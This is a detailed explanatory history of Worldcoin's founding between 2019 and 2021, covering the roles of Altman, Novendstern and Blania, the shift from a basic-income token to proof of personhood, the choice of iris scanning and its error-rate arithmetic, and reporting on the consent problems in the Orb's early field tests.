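# How Alex Blania and Sam Altman founded Worldcoin, 2019–2021

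## The three founders and how they came together

Worldcoin is a network that combines a digital identity with a cryptocurrency. To sign up, a person looks into the Orb, a sphere that photographs their irises and checks that a live human is present. The Orb computes a string of numbers, called the iris code, from the image, and the system compares it with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. If none match, the person receives a World ID, a digital credential, and can also receive some WLD, Worldcoin's currency. Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania started the project in 2019 and 2020. It has been called World since October 2024.

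The founders wanted to give everyone on earth a share of WLD, a tradable cryptocurrency token recorded on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. They took the idea from universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. A giveaway on that scale would fail if one person could pose as many different people to collect many shares, which is called a Sybil attack. The founders therefore needed proof of personhood, a way to show online that an account belongs to a real human who has no other account in the same system.

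Worldcoin is a project rather than a company. Tools for Humanity, a for-profit business with offices in San Francisco and Germany, develops the Orb and the software and has raised the money from investors. Blania is its chief executive and Altman its chairman. Since 2022 a nonprofit, the Worldcoin Foundation, has acted as the project's steward while Tools for Humanity continues to develop it, as Fortune (2023) explained. Reporters often use "Worldcoin" to mean the project, the company and the foundation together, which is usually harmless but can confuse the question of who founded what.

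Public accounts of the founding differ on the year, who approached whom and who was in charge, partly because of when they were published. Bloomberg's reporters broke the story in 2021, months before the founders were ready to shape any message, according to *Inside the Worldcoin Orb factory* (Vance, 2024). Most of the longer accounts date from 2023 or later, when ChatGPT had made Altman famous well beyond the technology business. The company's registration, an email, a first meeting and the start of serious work were also spread over roughly half a year, and people telling the story date the founding from different ones.

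### Three careers before Worldcoin

Altman was by far the best known of the three. He had founded a social network called Loopt at 19, and from 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises startups, including Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe. In 2019 he left to run OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory he had started in 2015 with Elon Musk and others. He was also interested in basic income. In 2016 he helped fund a study that gave low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month, TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* reported in 2025. Y Combinator under Altman planned its own basic-income experiments, which ran into delays and complications, Bloomberg reported in June 2021. In a 2019 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman discussed how a system that could pay everyone might avoid the need for governments to redistribute wealth.

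Novendstern came from finance, having worked at Bridgewater Associates, Ray Dalio's investment firm, and at Wave, a money-transfer startup. me.sh's *Max Novendstern*, a machine-generated profile and therefore a weak source, adds that he has a philosophy degree from Harvard and worked on the finance side of Wave in East Africa. If that is right, he had seen firsthand the kind of market where a new global currency would have to prove useful. Altman and Blania have described the founding in many interviews, and Novendstern appears in the story mostly through their recollections.

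Blania was a student who had grown up in Germany. He told TIME that he spent his youth building things that could potentially blow up while his peers went to parties. He studied physics and industrial engineering at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), which now features him in a series on its alumni (FAU, 2024). He then researched deep learning and quantum computing as a master's student at the Max Planck Institute and a researcher at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), according to *Alex Blania*, a biographical note from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some reporters have called him a doctoral student, but both TIME and the IAPP describe him as working towards a master's.

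Blania knew more about business than that biography suggests. Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corp*, an unofficial digest of company records, lists him as a former managing director of kowly UG, a small German startup that later went into liquidation. At Caltech he spent many evenings reading the blogs of startup gurus, including Altman's. In a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, he said he had read about Bitcoin fairly early but did not claim to have known cryptocurrency well before Worldcoin. The English text of that interview, ChainCatcher's *Sam Altman talks about Worldcoin* (2023), is a translation back from Chinese, so its substance is more reliable than its wording.

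### From a rejection to a first meeting

Blania's route to the project began in 2019, when he applied to Y Combinator, the firm Altman led until that year, and it turned him down. Angry, he wrote to Masha Bucher, an investor who had founded the venture firm Day One Ventures the year before and who, he thought, had once liked a picture of a car he built at 16. As he recalled to Garfinkle (2024), in *Day One Ventures closes its third fund at $150 million*, he told her that he believed she sat on the application committee and that "you didn't take me, and I think it's a huge mistake." Bucher answered that she had no idea what this was about but might be able to help in another way.

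Bucher introduced Blania to people in Silicon Valley, and he credits those introductions with shaping his career. It is unclear whether any of them led to Worldcoin. Garfinkle describes the introductions and then the founding without connecting the two, and mentions Bucher's firm again only later, as an investor.

Worldcoin approached Blania by email, also in 2019. TIME names the sender as Novendstern, who had been discussing a global cryptocurrency network with Altman and was looking with him for people with technical minds. Biographies of Blania that draw on Bloomberg Businessweek's August 2024 profile say Altman and Novendstern sent the email together in October. Blania, who received it, remembers only Novendstern as the sender. He said on Bankless that Novendstern wrote to him and attached a white paper, an early and very general statement of the idea. The difference may matter little,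 since Novendstern could well have written on behalf of both men.

He then drove to San Francisco. He spoke with Novendstern several times before interviewing with Altman. According to TIME, this first meeting took place over cappuccinos, and Altman laid out the convictions about AI, cryptocurrency and scale on which he wanted to build. Speaking at OpenAI in late 2023, Blania recalled Altman telling him, in what he thought was that first interview, that the main way the project could fail was if no one cared. The two spent more time together afterwards and, by Blania's account, he eventually became a co-founder. He left his studies to do so.

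*Alex Blania*, an article on the cryptocurrency wiki IQ.wiki, dates Blania's arrival at Caltech to September 2019 and his start at Worldcoin to January 2020. The wiki deserves some caution, but if those dates and the October email are all correct, Blania had been at Caltech for only a month or two when he received the offer, and for about four months when he started at Worldcoin.

### When the project began

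Altman told Bloomberg in 2021 that he conceived the idea in late 2019. Blania's account implies an earlier start, around the summer of 2019. He said on Bankless that serious work began in January 2020, and that he thought Altman and Novendstern had by then been studying the idea for about six months while both held full-time jobs elsewhere. In a talk at OpenAI, he repeated that he had joined six months after Altman started, and he counted three and a half years of work up to the July 2023 launch, which also puts the start of that work in January 2020.

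Company records support Blania's date. According to Ithildin's digest, Tools for Humanity was incorporated in Delaware on June 26, 2019, almost exactly six months before Altman says work began. But incorporation doesn't show what the company was planning. Altman and Novendstern may have formed it with a looser plan and settled on a currency for everyone later that year, so both men's dates could be right. Altman may also have been imprecise. On Bankless two years later, he gave a third answer, saying he had begun thinking about such a network many years earlier, mainly because of his work at OpenAI.

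Journalists are divided in the same way, and one has given both dates. In May 2023, Schwartz (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman raises $115 million for Worldcoin, the eyeball-scanning crypto project*, wrote that Worldcoin began in 2019, when Altman recruited Novendstern and Blania as founding members. Six months later, Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Altman's role 'not expected to change' at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin*, put the founding in 2020. The later year makes sense as the date a team started work, but 2019 is the better date for the company and the idea.

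### Co-founder or hired chief executive

In the second article, Schwartz also described Blania's role differently, writing that Altman and Novendstern founded the company and "hired" Blania as chief executive. In Vance's slightly different account, Altman started Tools for Humanity and recruited Blania. Bloomberg said in 2021 that there were three founders, without ranking them.

Worldcoin's own publicity went furthest in the other direction, tracing the original idea to all three men in a text that Nakadai (2023) quoted on the social network Nostr two days after the token's launch. Blania remembers it differently. He recalled that a white paper already existed when he heard of Worldcoin, and at OpenAI he described the idea as Altman's. Blania did not originate the plan, but he is a co-founder in the sense that he joined before there was a product or much of a staff and then led the building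 of both, which counts for a great deal in a hardware company.

Blania does not appear to have joined as chief executive either. He said at OpenAI that he started with the technology and took over the company later. Someone else must have been chief executive first, most likely Novendstern, whom TechCrunch's *Worldcoin co-founder leaves firm to start 'Blackrock for new economy'* (2022) called the "co-founder and former chief executive." Altman is unlikely to have held the job, since he told Bloomberg that he had been the first investor but had no role in daily operations and mainly gave advice when the company needed it.

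The filings also support this, but not conclusively. When a private company in the United States sells shares, it usually sends regulators a short notice that names its officers. Ithildin's digest lists Novendstern as president and chief financial officer in the 2021 notice. A second digest on the same site, Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corporation*, lists him as chief financial officer and secretary instead. The discrepancy matters because "president" often means the head of a company, which "secretary" never does. Only the original notice would settle it. Blania was certainly in charge by the end of June 2021, when Bloomberg described him, at 27, as the head of the venture, so the handover happened between January 2020 and June 2021. IQ.wiki lists him as chief executive from the first day, which is hard to reconcile with what he has said himself.

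Novendstern left in 2021, by Schwartz's account. The company did not publicize his departure, and TechCrunch first reported it in August 2022, when a spokesperson confirmed that he had left and said he still advised the startup. By then he was raising money for a venture called Mana, which he pitched to investors as an "AI venture capitalist" that would run by itself on a blockchain. He did not respond to TechCrunch's message. Neither TechCrunch nor Schwartz said why or in which month he left, so it is unclear whether he left soon after giving up the top job or stayed for a time under Blania. The company's March 2022 notice to regulators names Blania, Altman and the chief legal officer, Thomas Scott, but no longer names Novendstern.

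Tools for Humanity no longer includes Novendstern in the short history on its website, which gives its founders as Blania and Altman and the year as 2019. Blania's official biography, which Blockworks' *Alex Blania* reproduces, offers only weak support for the omission. It calls him co-founder of Tools for Humanity in one sentence and co-founder of the World network "with Sam Altman and Max Novendstern" in the next, which suggests that Novendstern helped to found the project but not the business. However, the text that Nakadai quoted in 2023 calls Tools for Humanity "their company," meaning all three men's, and Novendstern was an officer of it in 2021. Blania has the weakest claim of the three to have founded the business in June 2019, since by his own account he joined about six months later.

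## The first plan: a currency given to everyone

According to TIME, Altman told Blania when they first met that he was certain of three things. First, AI smarter than humans was inevitable, and soon nobody would be able to assume that a human had made what they read, saw or heard online. Second, cryptocurrency and other decentralized technologies, which no single company or government controls, would change the world. Third, a cryptocurrency network had to be large to be worth much. Altman wanted Worldcoin to combine all three ideas.

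TIME published that account in 2025. Blania had told the story differently in his 2023 talk at OpenAI, where he named two premises. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, was coming and that all of humanity should share the wealth it created. The second was that decentralized finance could give billions of people more freedom if it reached them. He mentioned defense against bots only as another use for the technology. Both versions start from AI, but TIME's focuses on deception rather than money. It matters which version is closer to what the founders believed at the time, because Tools for Humanity now promotes the Orb mainly as a defense against bots.

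### Paying people to join

A payment network is of little use to its first members because they have almost nobody to pay. PayPal, which Altman's mentor Peter Thiel co-founded, attracted people by giving $10 in credit to each new user and the person who invited them. TIME reported that PayPal spent less than $10 million of its initial funding on building its app and about $70 million on the referral program.

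Altman thought Worldcoin could do something similar by creating its own token and giving some to everyone who signed up. Each new member would make the token more useful, because holders would have one more person to trade with. More people would then want to buy it, which would raise the price, make the free share more valuable, and attract still more members.

PayPal had to pay every bonus in real money, while Worldcoin could create its rewards at almost no cost. In late 2023 Blania said the market valued the network at $15 billion and that most of this would go to users, far more than PayPal's $70 million. He also compared this spending with Bitcoin's, an analogy he borrowed from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The people who run Bitcoin spend billions of dollars a year on the computing that keeps it secure, but nobody had ever spent that much on recruiting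 people to a network.

Blania said people in cryptocurrency had been trying to make this work for about 20 years and had failed because they couldn't stop one person from joining many times. The incentive to cheat is strong. When WLD launched in July 2023, new members got 25 tokens, which Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, valued at about $59 in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*. Someone who enrolled 100 times would have made nearly $6,000. Fake members would also undermine the price, because their tokens would add to the supply without adding anyone to trade with. The founders therefore needed proof of personhood first, and they eventually settled on iris scans to provide it.

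A CoinDesk feature, which survives in translation as ChainCatcher's *What is inside the sphere?* (2023), describes Worldcoin as originally a project to give away Bitcoin. The company would have had to buy every coin, which would have removed its main advantage over PayPal. But Bloomberg reported in June 2021 that testers were receiving mostly Bitcoin because Worldcoin's own currency wasn't ready, so CoinDesk may have been describing a trial rather than an earlier plan.

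### Who would buy the token

Unlike PayPal's bonuses, which were worth $10 from the start, Worldcoin's tokens were worth only what someone would pay for them, and many people who signed up before July 2023 got just an IOU. Every step of the plan depended on people wanting to buy the token. A bigger network might make the token more useful, but its members could also sell their free share at once. If most of them did, the price would fall as the membership grew.

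CoinDesk asked Altman who would pay for the rewards. He said he hoped that, in the short term, people would buy the token because they believed in its future, and that these new buyers' money would fund the rewards. Jesse Walden, an early investor, thought it was a good question but didn't know of a clear answer, or whether the project needed one yet. He said most startups focus on growth first and find a business model later.

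Altman's answer is less evasive than Walden's, but it means that early members gain only if later buyers keep arriving. Bitcoin's early owners also depended on later buyers and found plenty, and Worldcoin found some too. WLD traded at around $2 to $2.70 in its first days. In 2025 TIME put the value of all the tokens in existence at about $12 billion, but warned that most were not in circulation and that the price had swung wildly. People were willing to buy the token, but that doesn't show that they wanted to use it as money.

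The deeper problem, White pointed out, was that people will spend a currency if its value is fairly stable but hoard it if they expect its price to rise. The growth plan relied on a rising price to attract members, while the larger ambition required them to spend the token in everyday life. Anna Stone of Good Dollar, a nonprofit that gives out its own cryptocurrency as a basic income, made a related point in an IEEE Spectrum article that StatNano (2022) republished. She said that free cryptocurrency is a powerful way to get people into a system, but that getting them to use it as a currency is a different challenge.

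Blania's best reply was that, on his travels, he had found that people in Nairobi, Nigeria and Argentina understood the appeal of cryptocurrency immediately, because their own currencies or financial systems were failing them. But this is an argument for cryptocurrency in general rather than for WLD, since someone escaping inflation in Argentina could use Worldcoin's app to hold a different coin.

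### Delivering a basic income

Altman hoped the same network could one day pay a universal basic income. TIME reported that he expected advanced AI to do most tasks better than humans and put many people out of work, so some redistribution of wealth might become necessary. But no financial system could send money to everyone in the world, and no one running such a scheme could stop a person from collecting twice or an AI from posing as a human to take a share.

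Worldcoin could help deliver a basic income, but not fund it. At OpenAI in 2023, an audience member who advised the Federal Reserve on financial technology asked Blania how the network would lead to a basic income. Blania said a company like OpenAI could decide to share some of its revenue with all Worldcoin users. "We are not solving UBI in any way or shape," he said, and agreed that Worldcoin was only the infrastructure for delivering one. When another questioner asked if the tokens would eventually run out unless AI made the economy much more productive, Blania said yes.

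Nobody had agreed to fund it. Fortune (2023) described the future payer as an "as-yet-undetermined organization," and Altman told CoinDesk that he had no specific plans for sharing the wealth from AGI. According to Futurism, he also told Reuters that week that he didn't expect UBI to become common until "very far in the future," but thought people should start experimenting.

The founders had another form of redistribution in mind. If everyone received an equal share of a new coin and its price rose, as Bitcoin's had, the poorest people would gain the most relative to what they owned. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and leading supporter of UBI, told IEEE Spectrum that this was unlikely to work because most people in the world are so poor that they spend everything they have right away. Most of them would soon have none of the currency left.

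Widerquist was criticizing a one-time gift, so his objection applies only partly to Worldcoin, which let members claim one token a week after its 2023 launch. At that summer's price, the tokens came to about $10 a month, while participants in the basic-income study Altman had helped fund received $1,000 a month.

### From sharing wealth to stopping bots

Altman described the core of the idea in January 2019, although he later told Bloomberg that he conceived Worldcoin in late 2019. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), Cowen asked him for the best-case scenario for cryptocurrency. Altman said he was excited about UBI but didn't think countries would introduce it soon. He imagined a system that gave every person on earth a coin and allowed "redistribution outside the control of any government." He also talked at length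 about AI, including the possibility that it would put 80 percent of the world out of work, but he did not raise the problem of bots posing as people.

In June 2021 Altman again spoke about redistribution, telling Bloomberg that he wanted to know whether technology could do it on a global scale. Blania stressed the many people who had no access to a financial system. He told Bloomberg that the iris scan was meant to stop people from registering more than once, though one of the company's job advertisements described a device that would ensure the "humanness and uniqueness" of everyone who signed up, which sounds like the later pitch. The Bloomberg article mentioned that OpenAI had software that could write authentic-seeming news stories, but did not link this to the Orb.

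By the official unveiling in October 2021, the emphasis had moved to cryptocurrency itself. The company told VentureBeat that only about 3 percent of people used cryptocurrency and that a free share would bring in the rest, improving equality of opportunity. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021) explained the scan as a way to stop people from claiming their share twice. In Forbes' *Worldcoin Wants To Give Cryptocurrency To Every Human On Earth* (2021), Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Worldcoin, called proof of personhood one of the internet's fundamental problems. None of these explanations mentioned AI, but Altman told Wired that the coin could one day distribute the enormous profits of advanced AI.

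By 2021, AI was part of the public case for Worldcoin as a source of wealth to share. None of these interviews and announcements gives AI bots as a reason for building it. The claim that Altman already had bots in mind in 2019 is based on accounts from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He may well have discussed them privately, and the first white paper or the company's own posts from 2021 could still show that he did. An internal presentation seen by BuzzFeed News described proving that a person is "human, unique, and alive" as an unsolved problem, but its date is unclear and the quoted line doesn't mention AI.

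White thinks Worldcoin's reasons changed with fashion, from redistribution to cryptocurrency during the boom and then to AI once Altman became its "poster boy." The timing mostly fits, but the company's interest in identity is older than ChatGPT. Blania told IEEE Spectrum that Dixon was the first to see the wider potential, about seven months after the team started work, probably around August 2020. The company began building World ID for other businesses to use in late 2021. In August 2022, a contractor recruiting students in Bangalore still pitched Worldcoin as a digital currency. Sven Seuken, the company's head of economics, admitted that the company needed to update its message, but said World ID would be "a really hard sell" to new users.

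ChatGPT made Worldcoin much easier to promote, and Fortune (2024) reported that the project then began positioning itself as a solution to the rise of AI. In *Introducing Worldcoin*, published on July 24, 2023, the day WLD launched, Blania and Altman (2023) hoped the project could increase economic opportunity, offer a reliable and private way to tell people from AI online, let the whole world take part in democratic decisions, and perhaps lead one day to a basic income funded by AI. They also said they had founded Worldcoin to create an "identity and financial network." Yet only months earlier, Blania had told IEEE Spectrum that the founders had asked what would happen if everyone received an equal share of a new cryptocurrency.

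The change was incomplete. *OpenAI's Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto UBI project*, a Reuters report by Tong, described World ID as the core offering, a way to prove that its holder was "a real human, not an AI bot." But the company's website still introduced Worldcoin as a collectively owned global currency, according to Context's *What is Worldcoin and what does it mean for our privacy?*.

By 2025 the founders were saying much less about basic income. Blania told TIME he had decided that Tools for Humanity should stop talking about it. He called basic income one potential answer and access to the latest AI models another. Altman had floated a similar idea, "universal basic compute," and said he still didn't know the right answer. At the Orb's American launch that April, he told the audience that the project had needed a way to authenticate humans in the age of AGI. A few days earlier,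 however, he had told TIME that the aim was not to avoid a "bot overrun." He preferred to talk about the good the project could do for people, although he accepted that AI systems would convincingly pretend to be human and that people would need to know what a human had authorized.

His company has been more willing to talk about bots. In June 2026 its chief business officer, Trevor Traina, told Birchall (2026) that employers would soon protect their staff from "the bot disease" by requiring verified identities for internal messages and even for entering buildings. He was also promoting a product that reserves concert tickets for verified humans. Birchall's article, *How to save the internet*, mentions neither a basic income nor WLD.

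### Selling the problem and the remedy

Altman's job at OpenAI becomes more awkward as Tools for Humanity talks more about bots. White accused him of selling both the poison and "the antidote to the poison." Birchall made the same objection three years later, noting that OpenAI had just released a more convincing image generator, which could increase demand for the Orb.

The two businesses could also help each other more directly. In 2023 Blania said they could partner on identity checks for OpenAI's services and on experiments with basic income. Tools for Humanity has since been working on a way for people to lend their World ID to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI is developing such agents, so Altman could benefit from admitting approved bots as well as from blocking unwanted ones.

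Altman rejected this picture when CoinDesk put it to him in 2023. He said that OpenAI and Worldcoin were developing together as the world changed, and that neither was a response to the other. The early statements partly support him, since he first described Worldcoin as a way to share wealth and not as protection from AI. But he had also said, in the Bankless interview that ChainCatcher translated, that the idea came mainly from his work at OpenAI. Worldcoin therefore seems to have been at least partly a response to that work.

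His reply also addresses only how the projects began, but the objection is mainly about who profits now. A stronger defense is that other companies build similar AI, so the internet would need some way to recognize humans even if OpenAI closed. Divya Siddarth, founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME that something like World ID is necessary, despite her concerns about it. This doesn't explain why Altman should have so much influence over it. He says that the network's many users will own and govern it in time. Tools for Humanity wrote in 2023 that building a system to let them do this was perhaps the project's hardest challenge.

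## From a written idea to the Orb

When Blania joined, Worldcoin was mainly a two- or three-page description written by Altman. The description included no device, and Blania said in his talk at OpenAI that building one was "the last thing we planned to do." He had told BuzzFeed News in April 2022 that the founders hadn't even wanted to use biometrics (recognizing people by measuring their bodies). The company repeated in January 2023 that it had not initially planned a device, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin shares details of open-source, iris biometrics-scanning 'Orb'*.

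Altman remembers it a little differently. In the Bankless interview that ChainCatcher translated, he said he thought about how they could scan the palms of everyone in the world when the founders first discussed the idea. So he had biometrics in mind early on, even if his written description left the method open and nobody expected to build the scanner.

Blania said the team spent much of its first year comparing three ways to stop people from joining twice, and built a working version of each: government identity documents, social networks and biometrics. Worldcoin explained its choice of biometrics in *How the Launch Works* in October 2021, and at more length in its 2023 white paper. The two explanations mostly agree, but the white paper relies more on arguments about AI.

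### The methods the team rejected

The team ruled out identity documents mainly because too many people lack them. In 2021 Worldcoin said that 1.1 billion people had no legally recognized identification. In 2023 the founders said on Bankless that less than half of the world's population had documents that a service could verify digitally.

Documents are also poor evidence that someone is new to a system. One person can hold a passport, a driver's license and papers from a second country, and the details on them change when people move or marry. WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, a copy of a chapter from the white paper, adds that criminals sell fake documents and officials can be corrupt. Another objection, which Blania raised at OpenAI, was that governments might attack an identity system if it became important enough.

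India's government has built something close to what Worldcoin wanted. Its Aadhaar program uses biometrics to give each resident a single identity number, and Blania said one of the program's founding technology chiefs now worked with his company. Aadhaar suggests a government can solve the technical problem within its own borders. But such a program doesn't help people whose governments can't or won't build one, or who don't trust their government with the data.

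Verifying people through their social connections appealed more to people in cryptocurrency because it needs no central authority. Some systems have existing members vouch for new ones, while others use software to analyze the pattern of a person's relationships, on the theory that it is hard to fake a second set of varied friends and colleagues. Blania met teams from large social networks and concluded that these systems were easy to break once money was involved, as it would be at Worldcoin.

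In 2021 the company was less critical of social verification, writing that it might produce a robust proof of personhood but would be difficult to scale. The white paper later added that AI would soon be able to build convincing social profiles in large numbers, which is a better reason to reject the method outright. The company didn't include this reason in its 2021 explanation, so it may not have influenced the original decision much.

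That left biometrics, most of which also had problems. Fingerprints wear down, and people can alter them with a cut. Scanning all ten fingers doesn't fully prevent cheating, because someone could combine fingers from different people. DNA is accurate but expensive to sequence, and it reveals far more about a person than whether they have signed up before. The founders said on Bankless that palms might have worked in theory, but nobody sold a suitable scanner. Faces were most convenient, since almost every phone has a camera, but they don't contain enough information to tell billions of people apart.

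The pattern of the iris differs even between identical twins and changes little over a lifetime. Worldcoin had an interest in defending its choice of the iris, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also says that organizations often choose iris recognition for large populations because it produces so few false matches, according to a Biometric Update article on World ID.

### One-to-many matching

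A phone that unlocks with face recognition compares the face in front of it with one stored face. Worldcoin checks each new person against everyone already enrolled, which is called one-to-many matching and makes even very small error rates matter.

Suppose that a comparison between two different people wrongly reports a match with probability f. It then gives the right answer with probability 1 − f. If N people have already enrolled, a new user has to get through N comparisons without a mistake, and the chance of that is (1 − f)^N, assuming the errors are independent. The chance that the system wrongly turns the new user away is therefore:

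1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, the system rejects about 1 percent of honest newcomers when it has 10,000 members, almost 10 percent when it has 100,000, and about 63 percent when it has a million. With 10 million members, practically nobody new can join.

Blania was wrong when he told the OpenAI audience that moving from one comparison to many caused an "exponential explosion in complexity." The number of comparisons for each new user grows in proportion to the membership, and even the total since the network began grows only with the square of the membership. But he was right that a fixed error rate eventually limits how large the system can grow. He explained this better in Blockworks' *Proving 'Humanness' Is No Easy Task on the Internet*, where he said that error rates get too high with hundreds of millions or billions of people.

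Worldcoin's solution was to use both eyes. In 2021 it aimed for a false match rate of one in a million for each eye, which would give one in a trillion for a person if errors in the two eyes were independent. At that rate, the billionth person to join would have a 0.1 percent chance of being rejected by mistake. The average across all billion people would be 0.05 percent, the figure the company published, which would mean 500,000 mistaken rejections.

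Requiring both eyes to match also makes cheating easier, because a person who returns for a second share gets through if the system fails to recognize even one eye. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another copied chapter of the white paper, gives an estimate from the project's earliest days. The team assumed that an outdoor scanner would fail to recognize a returning eye 0.5 percent of the time, so about one in a hundred attempts to join again would succeed if both eyes had to match. Rejecting people when only one eye matched would stop almost all of these attempts, but it would make the network nearly impossible to join after a few million sign-ups. By October 2021 the company aimed to let through only one repeat attempt in 7,000.

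These numbers are also why the team built hardware. Blania said on Bankless that none of the biometric devices the team tested had a high enough resolution for all of humanity, so the company designed its own lenses and cameras. The device also had to distinguish a living eye from a photograph or a screen, which Blania said took about as much engineering as the imaging.

Blania told OpenAI that the company had spent a quarter of a billion dollars solving the problem. TIME later put the cost of designing the Orb at $50 million and the total raised since 2019 at $244 million, so his figure probably covered the whole project.

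### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin thought that Worldcoin could start with biometrics and rely more on social networks later. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), published the day WLD launched, he pointed out that a person can join a vouching system only if they know someone already in it. A network that grew from a few hundred friends of its founders could miss entire regions of the world. But one that began with tens of millions of people who had already proved they were unique might work, and could gradually take over more of the checking from biometrics.

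Buterin wanted to move beyond the Orb partly because it requires so much trust in its manufacturer. Outsiders can't be certain that an Orb has no hidden way to create fake identities, and a single dishonest or hacked manufacturer could create an unlimited number of these identities. Vouching doesn't have this weakness, but it can expose who knows whom and may let rich or well-connected people collect several identities.

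When asked about this at OpenAI, Blania said Buterin's view was simply that distributing hardware around the world is hard. He agreed with the idea in principle and said he had people working on it, but he expected AI agents to build reputations so quickly that relying on social networks would be "a losing game."

Blania's answer left out the problem of trusting the manufacturer, though he said later in the talk that decentralization was the hardest engineering challenge. His point about AI is strong against systems that judge accounts by their online activity, but weaker against Buterin's plan, in which verified humans would vouch for people they know. A bot would first have to fool or bribe those humans.

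However, bribing people to register might not be difficult. Buterin expected many people to scan their eyes for $30 while holding up a code that gave someone else control of the new account. The Orb can't prevent this, because the scan is genuine. Buterin suggested letting people register again and cancel the account they had sold, but this would work only if Orbs were easy to find and most people understood what they were for.

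### The workshop in Erlangen

The project moved to Germany because of the pandemic. Blania told OpenAI that he lost his student visa and the United States then closed its border, leaving him and many of the founding team stuck in Germany. The company flew people from San Francisco to what he called a "random town," Erlangen, home of his old university. The team built the Orb there, and in late 2023 about half of the company's staff were still in Germany.

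Blania said on Bankless that the company began with four people who had just left college and had never worked anywhere. He can't have been counting Altman or Novendstern. Because Blania was inexperienced, Altman arranged for someone to meet him every week and tell him what he was doing badly, according to the CoinDesk feature that ChainCatcher translated.

The team used a 3D printer to make a new version of the Orb each week. One early model had two eyes, a mouth and a slot that dispensed physical tokens. It held 15 tokens, each containing the key to some Bitcoin. The team hoped that people would take cryptocurrency more seriously if they had something to hold, but soon gave up on the idea. The team also tried making the Orb vibrate to communicate with people.

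Early Orbs spoke in a robotic voice, telling users to come closer, back away or move left. This confused people, and some took selfies with the device instead. Thomas Meyerhoffer, a former Apple designer, gave the Orb its plain, shiny exterior. Blania told OpenAI that the chrome ball wasn't his decision, although he thought it had worked well.

Blania first tested the Orb on strangers in a German park while the rest of the team watched from a distance. He approached two young women and told one that the device could get her free Bitcoin and was only there to make sure she didn't collect it twice. She asked if he was crazy. Her friend agreed to a scan, and Blania later joked that she had probably just thought he was cute. He and a small team then carried the Orb around Berlin, where its appearance attracted curious people.

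By June 2021 there were fewer than 20 prototypes around the world, each costing about $5,000 to make, Blania told Bloomberg. At least one was already in Chile. Worldcoin's October 2021 post describes an operator there who had been signing people up for a little over six months, which means he started around April.

The Orb was still unreliable. When a senior Tools for Humanity executive visited Erlangen in August 2021 and tried to sign up, it failed several times to record her iris, according to an article excerpted by OODA Loop. By then, other people were using similar prototypes to scan members of the public in several countries.

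### What reporters found in the field tests

Two investigations of these tests appeared within a day of each other in April 2022. For BuzzFeed News, Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi interviewed eight current and former Orb operators, the local contractors who scanned people for Worldcoin. They also obtained contracts, confidential presentations and more than 100 screenshots of operators' discussions with executives. In MIT Technology Review's *Deception, exploited workers, and cash handouts*, Guo and Renaldi (2022) spoke to people who had been scanned.

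One of them was Iyus Ruswandi, a furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh. In December 2021 his mother woke him early and told him that a technology company was giving away social assistance at a local Islamic school. Some people had been in line since six in the morning. Village officials handed out numbered tickets while Worldcoin's representatives collected email addresses and phone numbers and scanned people's irises. Ruswandi asked what kind of charity it was, but learned nothing beyond what his mother had told him.

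Guo and Renaldi reported similar visits to villages, campuses, metro stops and markets in about two dozen countries, mostly in the developing world. People received cash, AirPods or promises of future wealth, and local officials sometimes received payments too, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*. Guo and Renaldi concluded that the company's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company admitted, and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent.

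BuzzFeed News found that consent was so weak partly because Worldcoin relied on operators to explain its lengthy English-language terms, privacy policy and consent form in local languages. But it normally paid operators $3 per sign-up, doubled the rate once they passed their target, and took away their Orbs if they signed up fewer than 500 people for two weeks in a row. An operator who explained everything carefully would have earned less and might have lost the job.

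Operators used the Orb to photograph irises, measure body temperature, map faces in three dimensions and record images of bodies. In June 2021 Blania told Bloomberg that the iris image would be deleted and never stored. By April 2022 the company had stored almost half a million iris scans to train its software. It said it would delete them once the software was good enough, but gave no date.

Blania may have been describing how the finished product would work. But tests were already under way when he spoke, and the people being scanned had good reason to care what was happening to their images. The company disclosed in the consent form that it would use the data to train its neural network, but this was little help to someone who couldn't read English.

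The Orb also sometimes failed at its main task, preventing repeat sign-ups. Two operators said they could sign up the same person more than once, and one said they had repeatedly scanned about 20 friends in a single night to increase their numbers. Blania acknowledged that repeat sign-ups had "definitely" happened and said some early prototypes hadn't worked properly. One Orb overheated in the sun, and another operator complained that 60 percent of sign-ups failed, which Worldcoin called an isolated outlier.

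Finding such faults was part of the purpose. Operators were told in their contract to think of themselves as product testers, and Blania said Kenya's heat caused reflections the team had never seen in its German office. But if the accounts in the two investigations are typical, most of the people being scanned thought they were getting money or aid. Guo and Renaldi wrote that the test users' bodies were "simply grist for Worldcoin's neural networks," in a passage quoted by Disconnect.

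### The company's reply

Blania told BuzzFeed News that communication and marketing could have been clearer in some places. When CoinDesk raised the MIT Technology Review investigation in 2023, he said that it had come out before the company completed its Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round, and that everything had changed since, though he added that this was not an excuse. The project was young, but it had raised about $25 million by June 2021, enough to pay for translating consent forms.

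One change was that by 2023, operators earned more if the people they signed up went on to use the app, which gave them a reason to explain it properly. The company had started moving in this direction in March 2022, before either investigation appeared. In some markets it began paying operators $5.30 for each user who came back to claim tokens at least three times, and 60 cents for each user who didn't. Operators' earnings fell, and some planned a strike.

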